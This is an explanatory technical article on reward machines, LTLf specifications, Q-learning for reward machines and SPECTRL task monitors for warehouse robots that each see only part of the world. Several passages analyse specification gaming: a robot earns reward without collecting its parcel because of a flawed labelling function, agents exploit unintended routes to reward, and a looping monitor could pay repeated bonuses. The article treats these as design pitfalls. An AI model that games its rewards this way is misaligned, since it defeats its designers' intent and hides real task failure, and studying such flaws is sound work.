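# Reward machines and finite-state task monitors for teams of agents that see only part of the world

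## Why a team of agents needs a record of task progress

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent (a program or a robot that runs one) learns by trial and error. After each action, it receives a number, the reward, that scores the result. Over many attempts it comes to favour the actions that bring in more reward. Many tasks come in stages, where one thing has to happen before another counts. A reward machine is a small finite-state machine that records which stage a task has reached and sets the agent's reward accordingly. A task monitor does much the same job, but a compiler builds it from a written specification of the task. Researchers devised both for a single agent. In a team whose members each see only their own surroundings, no member can follow the whole task just by looking, so the team needs something to record its progress.

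Three warehouse robots might each have to collect one parcel from their own shelf, in any order, and then all stand at the inspection point at the same moment. *DistSPECTRL* (Eappen and Jagannathan, 2022) describes a similar case, in which warehouse robots gather at a common point a few times a day for damage inspection. They gather because each inspection has a cost, and arriving one by one would require more inspections.

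### The decision problem for one robot and for three

The standard model of a single agent's problem is the Markov decision process, which Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, write as a list of five things, ⟨S, A, r, p, γ⟩. S is a finite set of states. For one robot on a floor of 100 cells, the state can simply be the cell in which it stands. A is the set of actions, say a step in one of four directions or a wait. The transition probability p(s′ | s, a) gives the chance of landing in state s′ after action a in state s, which leaves room for wheels that slip. The reward function r(s, a, s′) attaches a number to each such step, and the discount factor γ, which is above 0 and at most 1, sets how much less a late reward is worth than an early one. A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. The agent looks for the policy with the highest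 expected return,

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.95, a reward of 1 counts for about 0.36 after 20 steps and about 0.21 after 30, so a robot does better by finishing sooner.

Learning algorithms rely heavily on the Markov assumption that the next state and the reward depend only on the present state and action. Q-learning, for example, keeps a table with an estimate q(s, a) of the return that follows each action in each state. After every step, it moves the estimate slightly towards r + γ max q(s′, a′), the latest reward plus the discounted value of the best action from the new state. The table leads to an optimal policy in the limit, provided the agent visits every pair of state and action infinitely often. But if the reward depends on anything earlier than the present state and action, the table cannot represent that dependence.

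The usual extension to several agents is the Markov game. *Reward Machines for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Neary, Xu and colleagues, 2021) defines the cooperative version as ⟨S₁, …, S_N, A₁, …, A_N, p, R, γ⟩. Agent i has its own local states S_i and actions A_i. A joint state or joint action contains one local state or action for each agent, and R is a single reward shared by the whole team. The paper also assumes that the agents move independently, each with its own transition probabilities, so the joint transition probability is the product p(s′ | s, a) = ∏ p_i(s_i′ | s_i, a_i). Robots that can block each other in an aisle would break this assumption, so the warehouse example assumes wide aisles and an inspection point large enough for all the robots.

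Neary and colleagues reject using a single central learner for the whole team because the numbers of joint positions and joint actions grow exponentially with the number of robots, and because every robot would have to communicate with the central controller at every time step. Three robots on 100 cells have 100³, or a million, joint positions, and with five actions each they have 125 joint actions. Ten robots have 10²⁰ joint positions and nearly ten million joint actions.

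### A reward that depends on the past

In the warehouse, the environment state consists of the three robots' positions. Suppose that all three robots have just arrived at the inspection point. The team has finished and should be rewarded if each robot has been to its shelf, but not if robot 2 skipped its shelf. The positions and the last step that led to them are the same in both cases, so no function r(s, a, s′) of positions and actions can reward the team in only the first case. The reward for this task is non-Markovian, meaning that it depends on the sequence of states and not just on the latest one.

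Like the reward, the policy needs a record of task progress. *A Composable Specification Language for Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Jothimurugan, Alur and Bastani, 2020) gives the example of a robot that must reach a target q and then a target p. In one cell, q lies to the left and p to the right. A policy that maps cells to actions must choose the same action in that cell whether the robot is heading for q or for p.

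A reward that depends on history can be made Markovian again by adding just enough of that history to the state. This method is older than reward machines. Thiébaux, Gretton and colleagues (2011), in *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards*, credit it to work by Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove in 1996. The smallest example in the 2011 paper has two states, one where a proposition p is false and one where it is true, and gives a reward only the first time p becomes true. Adding one bit, "p has been true before", turns the two states into four. Only the state where p is true and the bit is false earns the reward, so ordinary methods apply. Thiébaux and colleagues prove that a policy for the enlarged process has the same value when carried back to the original. They also warn that designing the enlarged process by hand can be very difficult. Its size matters because many solution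 methods slow down as states multiply, so the state should include only the history that the reward depends on.

A finite-state machine is a natural place to keep that memory when a task has stages. It has a finite set of states, including a starting state, and a rule that gives the next state for each combination of current state and input. Here the inputs are events, which are high-level facts such as "button pressed". The four events in the warehouse are c1, c2 and c3, which occur when robots 1, 2 and 3 respectively collect their parcels, and m, which occurs when all three robots are at the inspection point at once. A labelling function L maps the environment state to the set of events that are true in it. In the warehouse, L takes the robots' three positions and returns, for instance, {c2} when robot 2 is at its shelf. Definitions of L differ slightly. Toro Icarte and colleagues define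 L over the whole step (s, a, s′), while Neary and colleagues also include the machine state as an input, so that the same position can count as an event at one stage of the task but not at another.

The machine for the warehouse must record which parcels the robots have collected. The three parcels give 2³ = 8 possibilities, from none to all three, and a final state for "inspected" brings the total to nine states. Suppose the events arrive in the order c2, m, c1, c3, m. The machine moves to "parcel 2 collected", stays there at the first m because two parcels are still missing, then moves to "parcels 1 and 2" and "all three". The second m takes it to the final state and gives a reward of 1. Every other step gives a reward of 0.

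Let u be the machine state and U the set of all machine states. Toro Icarte and colleagues show that the reward, though non-Markovian over S, is Markovian over the pairs (s, u), which are called augmented states. They also show that a policy on these pairs earns the same expected return as it would in the original task with the machine attached. Q-learning can therefore be run on the augmented states, though its table needs nine entries for every one in the original table. A reward machine has finitely many states, so it cannot express a reward that depends on how many times a robot has visited a cell if the count has no upper limit.

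### Nine states for the team, three for each robot

With N robots, the same construction gives 2^N + 1 states, because each additional parcel doubles the number of combinations. *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2018), the first paper on reward machines, already contains an example of this pattern. Its machine for an office robot that must fetch coffee and the mail in either order and then deliver both has five states, or 2² + 1.

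A robot that tracks only its own part of the task needs a record with just three states: parcel not yet collected, parcel collected, and inspected. With three robots, the total number of states is no smaller, since three records of three states also make nine. With ten robots, the team machine has 1,025 states, while the ten separate records have 30 in total. Eappen and Jagannathan give the general case for N agents and K subtasks, where one central monitor needs on the order of K^N states and separate monitors for each agent need on the order of NK in total.

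The learner gains more than these totals show. A central learner for three robots has a million joint positions times nine machine states, or nine million augmented states. A robot that learns alone, with its own cell and its own record, has 100 × 3 = 300 augmented states, and that number does not change as more robots join the team.

The separate records lack information about the other robots. Robot 1 sees its own position, but not where the others are or whether they have their parcels. It can register c1 without help because c1 happens at its own location, but m depends on all three robots, so robot 1 cannot detect it just by waiting at the inspection point. It also cannot run the nine-state machine on its own, because it does not observe c2 or c3. It needs to receive some information from outside, preferably as little as possible.

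### Acting on a partial view

A general model for teams in this position is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, defines it with a set of agents, a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, transition probabilities, one shared reward, a discount factor, and a horizon H that fixes the number of steps. The model also includes a set of possible observations O_i for each agent i and an observation function, which gives the probability of each combination of observations given the joint action and the resulting state. All agents act at the same time at every step. Each follows a local policy that maps its own history of actions and observations to its next action, and a solution is one local policy for each agent.

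An agent could also act on its latest observation alone, but Amato points out that such policies can be arbitrarily worse than policies that use the history. However, a history-based policy has to choose an action for every possible observation history, and a robot that sees one of 100 cells at each of 20 steps has up to 100²⁰ of them. With a three-state record of task progress, the policy only has to choose an action for each of the 300 combinations of cell and stage. This record leaves out some useful information. A robot that has waited a long time at the inspection point might reasonably guess that its teammates are nearly done, but the record doesn't include how long it has waited.

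Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, use the term Dec-MDP for the special case in which the agents' combined observations determine the state. The warehouse fits this definition as far as positions are concerned, because the three robots' combined observations give the complete environment state. If each robot also remembers its own parcel, their combined memories give the stage of the task too. The robots still have difficulty because nobody in the warehouse combines these observations and memories.

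Bernstein and colleagues prove that finding an optimal joint policy over a finite horizon is complete for nondeterministic exponential time, for Dec-POMDPs with two or more agents and for Dec-MDPs with three or more. No polynomial-time algorithm can exist for either, and the worst case most likely takes doubly exponential time. A single-agent Markov decision process can be solved in polynomial time. These are worst-case results, and problems with more structure can be easier. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011) proves that a Dec-MDP whose agents have independent transitions and independent observations is NP-complete, which is still hard but much less so. The warehouse robots come close to that easier class, because none of them affects how another moves or what another sees. But the inspection makes them depend on each other, since it ends the task for all three at once.

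In practice, most researchers reduce the problem through centralised training with decentralised execution, which gives agents more information while they learn than they will have when they act. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the usual arrangement, in which agents train in a simulator where central information is available and then act in the real, decentralised environment. During training the algorithm may use any information, including the true state and the other agents' policies, but afterwards each agent has only its own history. Amato traces the idea to centralised planning for decentralised teams and, before that, to the economics of team decisions in the 1950s. He adds that, to his knowledge, nobody has formally defined it.

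In the warehouse example, the simulator has access to all three positions during training, so it can run the nine-state machine and give the reward of 1 at the right moment. But if the trained policies take the team's machine state as an input, each robot will also need that input on the warehouse floor, where there is no simulator. The robots must then either learn to act on smaller records that they can maintain themselves or communicate with each other.

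### Where the machines came from

Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced reward machines in 2018 for a single agent, with the designer writing the machine directly. In 2019, Jothimurugan and colleagues introduced SPECTRL, a tool that compiles a short formal specification into a task monitor with registers for storing real numbers. Neary and colleagues extended reward machines to teams in 2021 by splitting the team's machine into smaller ones, one for each agent. In 2022, Eappen and Jagannathan extended task monitors to teams by giving every agent a copy of the same monitor and having the agents vote when their copies must change state together. Research on reward machines had still dealt mainly with single agents, according to *Decentralizing Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Causal Information* (Corazza, Partovi Aria and colleagues, 2025).

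## Reward machines: turning a temporal task into states and rewards

Neary and colleagues define a reward machine as a tuple ⟨U, u_I, Σ, δ, σ, F⟩. U is the finite set of machine states, u_I is the initial state, and Σ is the set of events. The transition function δ(u, e) gives the state that follows u when event e occurs. The output function σ(u, u′) gives the reward for moving from u to u′. F is the set of final states, in which the task is complete.

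For example, a single warehouse robot might have to collect a parcel and then go for inspection. Its machine reads two events, c when the robot collects the parcel and m when it is at the inspection point. The machine has three states, "empty", "loaded" and "inspected", and starts in "empty". Event c moves it from "empty" to "loaded", event m moves it from "loaded" to "inspected", and any other event leaves it in its current state. The only final state is "inspected".

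Neary and colleagues consider only task-completion machines, in which the reward σ(u, u′) is 1 if u′ is a final state and u is not, and 0 otherwise. No transition leaves a final state, so the machine gives a reward of 1 at most once.

A run of the machine on a sequence of events is the list of states the machine passes through, where δ determines each next state from the current state and event. On the sequence m, c, m, the robot's machine starts in "empty", stays there on the first m, moves to "loaded" on c, and moves to "inspected" on the second m, with rewards 0, 0 and 1. The sequence completes the task because the run ends in a final state. The run on m, c ends in "loaded" with a total reward of 0.

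The original machines of Toro Icarte and colleagues are more general. They read the whole set of events that are true at a time step, and they can output a reward function over (s, a, s′) instead of a fixed number, which allows, for example, a small penalty for wasted energy. Neary and colleagues feed their machine one event at a time, in no particular order when several happen in the same step. If c and m were true together, reading c first would finish the task, but reading m first would leave the robot's machine at "loaded". This cannot happen in the warehouse because the shelf and the inspection point are different cells, but a designer has to check for such ties.

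### Joining the machine to the environment

Combining the environment with the machine gives a larger Markov decision process, the product, whose states are the augmented states (s, u). Its transition probabilities and rewards are

p′((s′, u′) | (s, u), a) = p(s′ | s, a) if u′ = δ(u, L(s, a, s′)), and 0 otherwise,

r′((s, u), a, (s′, u′)) = σ(u, u′).

Chance enters only through the robot's movement. Given the step from s to s′, the new machine state follows with certainty.

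Suppose the robot is one cell away from the inspection point, and a step towards it succeeds with probability 0.9. If the machine is in "loaded" and the step succeeds, the machine moves to "inspected" and the robot earns a reward of 1. If the machine is in "empty", it stays there even when the step succeeds, and the reward is 0. The same step can earn different rewards because the two cases start from different augmented states.

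The reward depends only on u and u′, and u′ depends only on u and the latest step. If two histories end in the same augmented state, the same future actions therefore give the same probabilities of later states and rewards, so the Markov assumption holds in the product.

### A logic for finite histories

Drawing states and arrows by hand is easy for three states but error-prone for thirty. An alternative is to write the task as a logical formula and let a program build the machine. A common choice is linear temporal logic, or LTL, which adds operators for time to the ordinary "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "not" (¬). Standard LTL describes infinite sequences. The variant for tasks that end, LTLf, describes finite traces, where a trace lists the set of events that are true at each time step. It has four main operators:

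- X φ ("next") holds at a step if there is a following step and φ holds there.
- F φ ("eventually") holds if φ holds now or at some later step.
- G φ ("always") holds if φ holds now and at every later step.
- φ U ψ ("until") holds if ψ holds now or at some later step, and φ holds at every step before that.

Inside a formula, F and U always have these meanings and do not stand for sets of machine states. A trace satisfies a formula if the formula holds at the trace's first step. X φ is false at the last step, whatever φ is.

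The robot's task can now be written as F(c ∧ X F m), which means that the robot collects its parcel at some step and is at the inspection point at some later step.

### Three formulas become three states

One way to build the machine is to rewrite the formula after each time step, so that it always describes what the rest of the trace must satisfy. *Teaching Multiple Tasks to an RL Agent using LTL* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2018) used this technique, called progression, to speed up reinforcement learning. The rules follow from the definitions above. An event becomes "true" if it has just occurred and "false" if not. X φ becomes φ. F φ becomes "φ rewritten, or F φ", because the robot can satisfy φ now or later.

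Start with F(c ∧ X F m). If c does not occur, the part in brackets becomes false, which leaves the original formula unchanged. If c does occur, the result is

F m ∨ F(c ∧ X F m).

The right-hand side holds only if m occurs at some point, in which case the left-hand side holds too. The whole expression therefore simplifies to F m. The formula stays F m until a step where m occurs, then becomes "true" and stays "true".

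No other formulas appear, so the machine needs three states, one for each of F(c ∧ X F m), F m and "true". These are the earlier states "empty", "loaded" and "inspected", respectively. The state for "true" is final because nothing is left to satisfy.

### Two meanings of "collect, then inspect"

The same English instruction could also mean that the robot must not go to the inspection point until it has its parcel. The formula for that is (¬m U c) ∧ F m. The two formulas agree on many traces but not all.

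| Trace | F(c ∧ X F m) | (¬m U c) ∧ F m |
|---|---|---|
| c, then m | satisfied | satisfied |
| m, then c | violated | violated |
| m, then c, then m | satisfied | violated |
| c and m in the same step, then the end | violated | satisfied |

Rewriting the second formula gives a machine with four states. If m occurs before c, the formula becomes "false" and stays false, so the machine enters a dead end from which the robot can never earn the reward. If the only aisle to the shelf runs through the inspection point, a robot with this machine cannot succeed. With F(c ∧ X F m), the same robot can pass through the inspection point and continue the task. But it also loses only time if it goes for a pointless inspection first, and the warehouse may have to pay for that inspection.

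The phrase "collect, then inspect" fits both machines, so either someone has to choose one or the robot has to allow for both. *Planning with Uncertain Specifications (PUnS)* (2019) takes the latter approach and represents the task as a probability distribution over several LTL formulas.

### What a compiler guarantees

*LTL and Beyond* (Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues, 2019) gives a general method for translating formulas into a reward machine. The designer supplies a list of formulas, each with a reward, and the agent receives that reward at every step where its history so far satisfies the formula. The compiler turns each formula into a deterministic finite automaton, a finite-state machine that only accepts or rejects. It then combines the automata into one reward machine, whose state records the current state of every automaton. The reward at each step is the sum of the rewards for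 the formulas whose automata are in an accepting state.

Camacho and colleagues prove that the compiled machine gives exactly the reward that the list of formulas specifies, for every possible history. With n formulas whose automata have m₁, …, m_n states, the machine can have up to m₁ × … × m_n states. The size of a single automaton can also be doubly exponential in the length of its formula. For a formula of length k, that is on the order of 2 to the power 2ᵏ states, or over four billion for k = 5. This is the worst case, and Camacho and colleagues point to translation tools that work well in practice.

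A correct translation can still produce rewards the designer didn't intend. Once a history satisfies F(c ∧ X F m), every extension of it does too, so the compiled machine would reward the robot again at every step after the inspection. In their example of a robot that brings coffee to an office, Camacho and colleagues add a clause to the formula so that the robot is rewarded only once. The task-completion form avoids the problem because it gives a reward only on entry to a final state and then stops.

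Besides LTLf, the method works for regular expressions, a version of LTL that describes the past, and parts of some programming languages, provided that a finite automaton can represent each formula. A learning algorithm for reward machines then works with all of these languages.

### Learning one Q-function for each machine state

Ordinary Q-learning on the product is enough to learn the task, but it makes no use of the fact that the machine's rules are known in advance. Q-learning for reward machines, or QRM, which Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced in their 2018 paper, uses those rules to learn more from each step. It keeps a separate table of estimates, q_u(s, a), for each machine state u. One time step goes as follows:

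1. The robot is in environment state s and the machine is in state u. The robot chooses an action a from the table q_u, usually the one with the highest value and occasionally a random one.
2. The robot lands in s′. The labelling function returns the events, and the machine moves to u′ and pays a reward r.
3. The algorithm replaces q_u(s, a) with (1 − α) q_u(s, a) + α(r + γ max q_u′(s′, a′)). The learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves, and the future value comes from the table for the new machine state.
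4. For every other machine state v, the algorithm works out which reward and next state the same events would have produced from v. It then updates q_v(s, a) in the same way.
5. The robot continues from s′ and u′, unless u′ is a final state, which ends the attempt and has no future value.

Suppose that all the tables contain zeros, α is 0.5, and the robot steps onto the inspection point without its parcel. The machine stays in "empty" and gives a reward of 0, so q_empty does not change. But if the machine had been in "loaded", it would have moved to "inspected" and given a reward of 1. The algorithm therefore raises the value of that step in q_loaded from 0 to 0.5, so the robot starts to learn the way to the inspection point before it has ever collected a parcel.

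These extra updates are valid because the robot's movement does not depend on the machine state. The robot moves to cell s′ with the same probability p(s′ | s, a) whether or not it has its parcel. A door that opens only after someone presses a button would break this assumption, unless the environment state records whether the door is open.

With tables, QRM converges to an optimal policy as the number and length of the attempts go to infinity. The proof by Toro Icarte and colleagues shows that each QRM update is the same as a Q-learning update on the product, then relies on the known convergence of Q-learning. It assumes that the robot tries every action in every state infinitely often, which occasional random actions ensure for any state the robot can keep reaching. The usual convergence theorem for Q-learning also requires a learning rate that shrinks at a suitable pace, which the proof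 does not mention. The setting also assumes finitely many states and actions, a labelling function that never makes a mistake, and a single agent in an environment whose rules stay fixed. The guarantee no longer holds if neural networks replace the tables, as they must when there are too many states to list.

In one of the original experiments, an agent in a small simulated office had to learn four tasks, such as delivering coffee, delivering mail or patrolling four locations, without stepping on any decorations. Toro Icarte and colleagues ran 30 trials and compared QRM with ordinary Q-learning and with two hierarchical methods, which learn a separate policy for each subgoal. QRM quickly learned all four tasks optimally. The hierarchical methods settled on worse policies, and ordinary Q-learning had not found an optimal policy by the end of training.

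The hierarchical methods fell short because a policy trained only to fetch coffee goes to the nearest coffee machine, even if another one is closer to the office. QRM avoids this mistake because the value it assigns to picking up coffee in a given cell includes the value of doing the rest of the task from there. The comparison with ordinary Q-learning somewhat favors QRM, which could use its experience from one task to improve at the other three. When Toro Icarte and colleagues later trained agents on just the hardest of the four tasks, QRM still performed better, but by a smaller margin.

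It also needs more computation. For that single office task, the average running time rose from 2.5 seconds with ordinary Q-learning to 11.9 seconds with the extra updates. With ten tasks in a larger grid based on the game Minecraft, it rose from 1.3 minutes to 49.2 minutes, because every step updated the tables for every state of every task's machine. Running the updates in parallel reduces the delay.

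### Tasks that no reward machine can express

A reward machine can distinguish two histories only if they lead to different machine states. This limits it to regular languages, the sets of event sequences that a finite-state machine can recognise. Suppose a robot may take any number of crates and must return exactly as many. A machine with n states cannot track n + 1 different numbers of crates, because at least two numbers would share a state, and that state would not determine how many crates were still missing. If the robot can never take more than 20 crates, 21 states are enough for the count.

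LTLf is weaker still. De Giacomo and Vardi show in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (2013) that it can express less than it first appears to. For instance, a two-state machine can record whether a robot has visited the inspection point an even or an odd number of times, but no LTLf formula can express the difference. De Giacomo and Vardi propose a richer logic, linear dynamic logic on finite traces, which can describe everything a finite automaton can recognise and requires essentially no extra computation, though Camacho and colleagues find its syntax less intuitive.

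Tasks that never end are harder to classify. A reward machine can run forever if it has no final states and gives rewards for certain transitions. Toro Icarte and colleagues used one to train a simulated cheetah-like robot to run back and forth between two points, with a reward of 1,000 for each lap. But if the requirement is that a robot must keep returning for inspection forever, written G F m, the robot might still satisfy or violate it after any finite history, so a machine could never enter a final state that marks success.

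Such tasks need a different acceptance condition. A Büchi automaton, for example, accepts an infinite run that passes through certain marked states infinitely often. *DeepLTL* (2024) presents a learning agent that handles both finite and infinite tasks in LTL, including ones it did not train on. Its results are experimental, and some temporal logic objectives provably cannot be learned with the usual guarantees.

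### Who writes the machine

An expert who draws a reward machine, or writes a formula to be compiled into one, can easily prescribe more than the task requires. Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues (2024), in *Maximally Permissive Reward Machines*, point out that a policy can therefore be optimal for the machine without being optimal for the task. If the machine requires event a before event b when the task allows either order, the agent never learns that doing b first would sometimes be quicker.

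They generate the machine with planning software from a description of the available actions and their effects. In one of their examples, an agent can build the bridge it needs from wood and iron in a factory, or from wood and grass in a toolshed. A machine based on a single plan allows only one of these methods. Varricchione and colleagues instead combine all the plans that reach the goal, and prove that an optimal policy for the combined machine earns at least as much reward as an optimal policy for any single-plan machine. If the description also captures every relevant feature of the environment, the policy is optimal for the task itself. The number of plans can grow exponentially with the number of actions, but they expect the high-level descriptions to be small enough for this to be manageable.

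Reward machines might also be generated from ordinary language. Camacho and colleagues suggested in 2019 that software could, in principle, translate controlled subsets of natural language into reward machines. A large language model can attempt the same with unrestricted English, writing either a formula or the machine's states and transitions. The theorem about correct compilation does not cover that step. Given "collect, then inspect", the model might produce either of the two formulas above, and a compiler would correctly compile the wrong one. A practical check is to run the machine on short traces such as m, c, m and show the user which ones earn a reward, since the user can judge those without knowing any logic.

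Even a machine that matches the designer's intention exactly can reward the wrong behaviour if the labelling function is inaccurate. The warehouse's labelling function marks a parcel as collected whenever the robot is at the parcel's shelf. A robot that drives to the shelf, picks up nothing and leaves would still get its reward after the inspection. Since picking up the parcel takes time and later rewards are worth less, the optimal policy is to leave the parcel behind, and QRM would converge to that policy.

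If the labelling function for the simulated office had no event for stepping on a decoration, no formula over the remaining events could forbid it. Toro Icarte and colleagues acknowledge that designers may forget to penalise unwanted side effects, that agents may find unintended ways to earn reward, and that reward machines do not generally solve either problem. They also assume perfect event detectors, an assumption they call unrealistic for many real applications. If a detector is known to fail with a certain probability, it is unclear which state the machine should move to next. The methods that Toro Icarte and colleagues surveyed for learning the machine from experience still needed a correct labelling function.

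## Task monitors that also measure how close a goal is

A task-completion reward machine gives a reward of 0 both to a robot that carries its parcel almost to the inspection point and to one that never moves. On a long task, a learner may make thousands of attempts before it earns its first reward. SPECTRL, a tool that Jothimurugan and colleagues built for a single robot, also measures how close the robot came to its next goal. It works with continuous positions and speeds, which can't all be listed in a table of states.

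### Four constructs

A SPECTRL specification is true or false of a trajectory, the sequence s₀, a₀, s₁, …, s_t of states and actions in one attempt. Its building blocks are predicates, which are true or false of a single state, such as "within 1 metre of the shelf". The user defines the basic predicates and can join them with ∧ and ∨. Four constructs then turn a predicate b and smaller specifications φ, φ₁ and φ₂ into a specification:

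- achieve b holds if b is true in at least one state.
- φ ensuring b holds if φ holds and b is true in every state.
- φ₁ ; φ₂ holds if some cut divides the trajectory so that φ₁ holds on the first part and φ₂ on the second.
- φ₁ or φ₂ holds if at least one of the two holds.

The definitions ignore the last state s_t, so the state at a cut counts only towards the second part.

In this language, "collect, then inspect" is

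achieve reach(shelf) ; achieve reach(inspection).

Like F(c ∧ X F m), this specification lets the robot pass through the inspection point on its way to the shelf. To forbid this, the user adds "ensuring away from inspection" to the first half only. The language has no loops. It also has no "and" between specifications, so if a robot must visit three shelves in any order, the user has to write out all six orders and join them with "or".

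### Putting a number on a predicate

The user also gives each basic predicate a number that is positive exactly when the predicate is true, and larger the more clearly it is true. These numbers are the quantitative semantics. For reaching a point x and avoiding a region O, Jothimurugan and colleagues use

reach(x) = 1 − d(s, x), avoid(O) = d(s, O),

where d is the distance from the robot's state s, taken as the larger of the horizontal and vertical differences. At 0.3 metres from the shelf, reach(shelf) is 0.7. At 1 metre it is 0, which counts as false, and at 4 metres it is −3. The value of b₁ ∧ b₂ is the smaller of the two numbers, and that of b₁ ∨ b₂ is the larger, so the sign still shows whether the combination is true. The minimum compares the numbers directly, whatever their units. If one predicate measures metres and another litres of fuel, the choice of units decides which of them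 limits the score.

The same idea extends to whole specifications. The value of "achieve b" is the highest value that b takes along the trajectory, "ensuring" takes a minimum, and a sequence of tasks gets the value of the best way to divide the trajectory among them. This value could serve directly as the reward, but the best division depends on the complete trajectory. The task monitor keeps the record of progress that the robot still needs during the attempt.

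### The monitor and its registers

A task monitor is a tuple (Q, X, Σ, U, Δ, q₀, v₀, F, ρ). Q is the finite set of monitor states, with initial state q₀ and final states F. X is the set of registers, which start with the values v₀. Σ contains the guards, which are conditions on the environment state and the registers, and U contains the rules for updating registers. Each transition in Δ has the form (q, σ, u, q′). If the guard σ is true, the monitor can move from q to q′ and update the registers by the rule u. ρ computes a score from the environment state, the final monitor state and the registers at the end of the attempt.

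Suppose the robot works in a straight aisle 6 metres long, with the inspection point at 0, the shelf at 4, and a forklift lane from 5 to 6. It must collect and then inspect, while avoiding the lane. The compiler builds a two-state monitor for each "achieve" and links them, which gives four monitor states: "empty", "loaded", "under way" and "inspected". The guard between "loaded" and "under way" checks that the first subtask has a positive score. If the robot is already at the inspection point, the monitor can also go straight from "loaded" to "inspected". Every state has a self-loop, a transition back to itself that is always available.

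Register x₁ stores the value of reach(shelf) when the monitor leaves "empty", and x₂ stores the value of reach(inspection) when the monitor enters "inspected". Register x₃ holds the shortest distance to the lane so far. The table shows the registers after each step of one attempt.

| Step | Position | Monitor state after the step | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | | empty | 0 | 0 | ∞ |
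| 0 | 2.0 | empty | 0 | 0 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 3.2 | empty | 0 | 0 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 3.9 | loaded | 0.9 | 0 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 2.4 | under way | 0.9 | 0 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 0.9 | under way | 0.9 | 0 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 0.3 | inspected | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.1 |

The score is 0.7, the smallest of the three register values. At step 1 the robot was already within 1 metre of the shelf, so the monitor could have moved to "loaded" with x₁ = 0.2. At step 4 the monitor could have moved to "inspected" with x₂ = 0.1. An attempt that made both transitions at these earlier steps would have scored 0.1 for the same robot movements.

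The robot's policy makes the choices that the guards leave open. At each step, it picks a movement and a transition together, based on the augmented state (s, q, v), where v lists the register values. An attempt that ends outside the final states scores −∞. Jothimurugan and colleagues prove that a trajectory satisfies the specification if and only if some series of permitted transitions gives it a positive score. The theorem does not ensure that the policy finds that series. For example, a robot that visits the shelf and then the inspection point still scores −∞ if its policy always picks the self-loop.

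The scores also rank some outcomes in an order that a designer might not want. If the robot strays into the forklift lane while the monitor is in "under way", register x₃ drops to 0. The robot can then go for inspection and the attempt will still end in "inspected", because the last guard checks only the distance to the inspection point. The final score of 0 correctly marks the task as failed, but it is higher than the −∞ for a robot that stayed out of the lane and ran out of time.

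### Partial credit for unfinished attempts

A score of −∞ for every unfinished attempt would leave the learner with nothing to improve on. SPECTRL therefore computes a shaped reward, which gives partial credit. For a non-final monitor state q, let α(s, q, v) be the highest value among the guards of the transitions that leave q. In "empty", α is simply reach(shelf). For an attempt that ends in q, the shaped reward is

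(best α since the monitor entered q) + 2C_u(d_q − D) + C_ℓ.

Here d_q is the depth of q, which is the length of the longest path to q from the initial state, and D is the greatest depth in the monitor. C_u is an upper bound on |α|, and C_ℓ is lower than any score a finished attempt can get. Finished attempts keep their ordinary score.

Without the depth term, collecting the parcel would cost the robot reward. At the shelf with the monitor in "empty", α is 1. Once the monitor is in "under way", the next goal is 4 metres off and α is −3. The depth term has to outweigh any such drop. The largest possible drop is from C_u to −C_u, or 2C_u, which is exactly what each extra level of depth adds. In symbols, an attempt that ends one level deeper, at d + 1, earns at least

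−C_u + 2C_u(d + 1 − D) + C_ℓ = C_u + 2C_u(d − D) + C_ℓ,

which is the most that an attempt ending at depth d can earn. The deeper attempt therefore never ranks below the shallower one, though in the extreme case they can tie. Unfinished attempts reach depth D − 1 at most, so they earn no more than C_ℓ − C_u, which is below every finished attempt.

In the aisle, α lies between −5 and 1, so C_u = 5 works. The lowest score for a finished attempt is 0, so C_ℓ can be −1, and D is 3. Attempts that end in "empty" score between −36 and −26, those that end in "loaded" between −26 and −16, and those that end in "under way" between −16 and −6.

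Jothimurugan and colleagues prove that shaping never reverses the order of two attempts whose original scores differ. In a deterministic environment, each policy produces one trajectory from a given start, so the best policy stays the best. When chance is involved, the learner compares average scores, which the guarantee does not cover. Suppose policy A finishes 50 per cent of its attempts with a score of 0.7 and ends the rest in "empty" with −31, while policy B finishes 40 per cent with the same score and ends the rest in "under way" with −11. The averages are about −15.2 for A and −6.3 for B, so the learner prefers B even though it completes the task less often. Jothimurugan and colleagues report that shaping nevertheless worked well in their noisy simulations.

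The measure of closeness can also mislead a learner. If a rack stands between the robot and the shelf, 1 − d(s, x) peaks against the rack, and the learner may settle there instead of finding a way around it.

Some other tools leave the size of the partial credit to the user. In one experiment in *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (2025), the agent received a bonus of 10 whenever the monitor changed state. If a monitor has loops, an agent could collect such a bonus repeatedly by going around them. SPECTRL's monitors have no loops except self-loops, and its reward depends on where the attempt ends.

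Because SPECTRL scores whole attempts, its creators trained policies with augmented random search, which tries random changes to a policy's parameters and adjusts them in the directions that raise the total score. More common algorithms need a reward at every step. Eappen and Jagannathan adapt SPECTRL to them by giving the whole score as the reward at the last step and 0 before that, which preserves the ranking of attempts.

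### The original experiments

Jothimurugan and colleagues tested SPECTRL on a simulated robot that moved in a plane with random noise in its movements and limited fuel. The robot had 40 steps to complete each of seven tasks. Most tasks required it to visit one to five points in sequence while avoiding a square obstacle. One added a fuel constraint, and another offered a choice of first goal. They compared SPECTRL with TLTL, which uses the quantitative value of a temporal formula directly as the reward, with the constrained cross-entropy method, which is designed for tasks with constraints, and with a version of SPECTRL without the shaped reward.

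SPECTRL came close to 100 per cent success in all five training runs on the first five tasks, and in four of five runs on the sequences of four and five points. The published curves leave out the best and worst of the five runs, so they do not show the failures. In at least some runs, TLTL, one of the two comparison methods, did about as well on three of the simpler tasks. Both comparison methods did poorly on sequences of three or more points. Without shaping, SPECTRL could learn only if a random policy happened to reach a final state.

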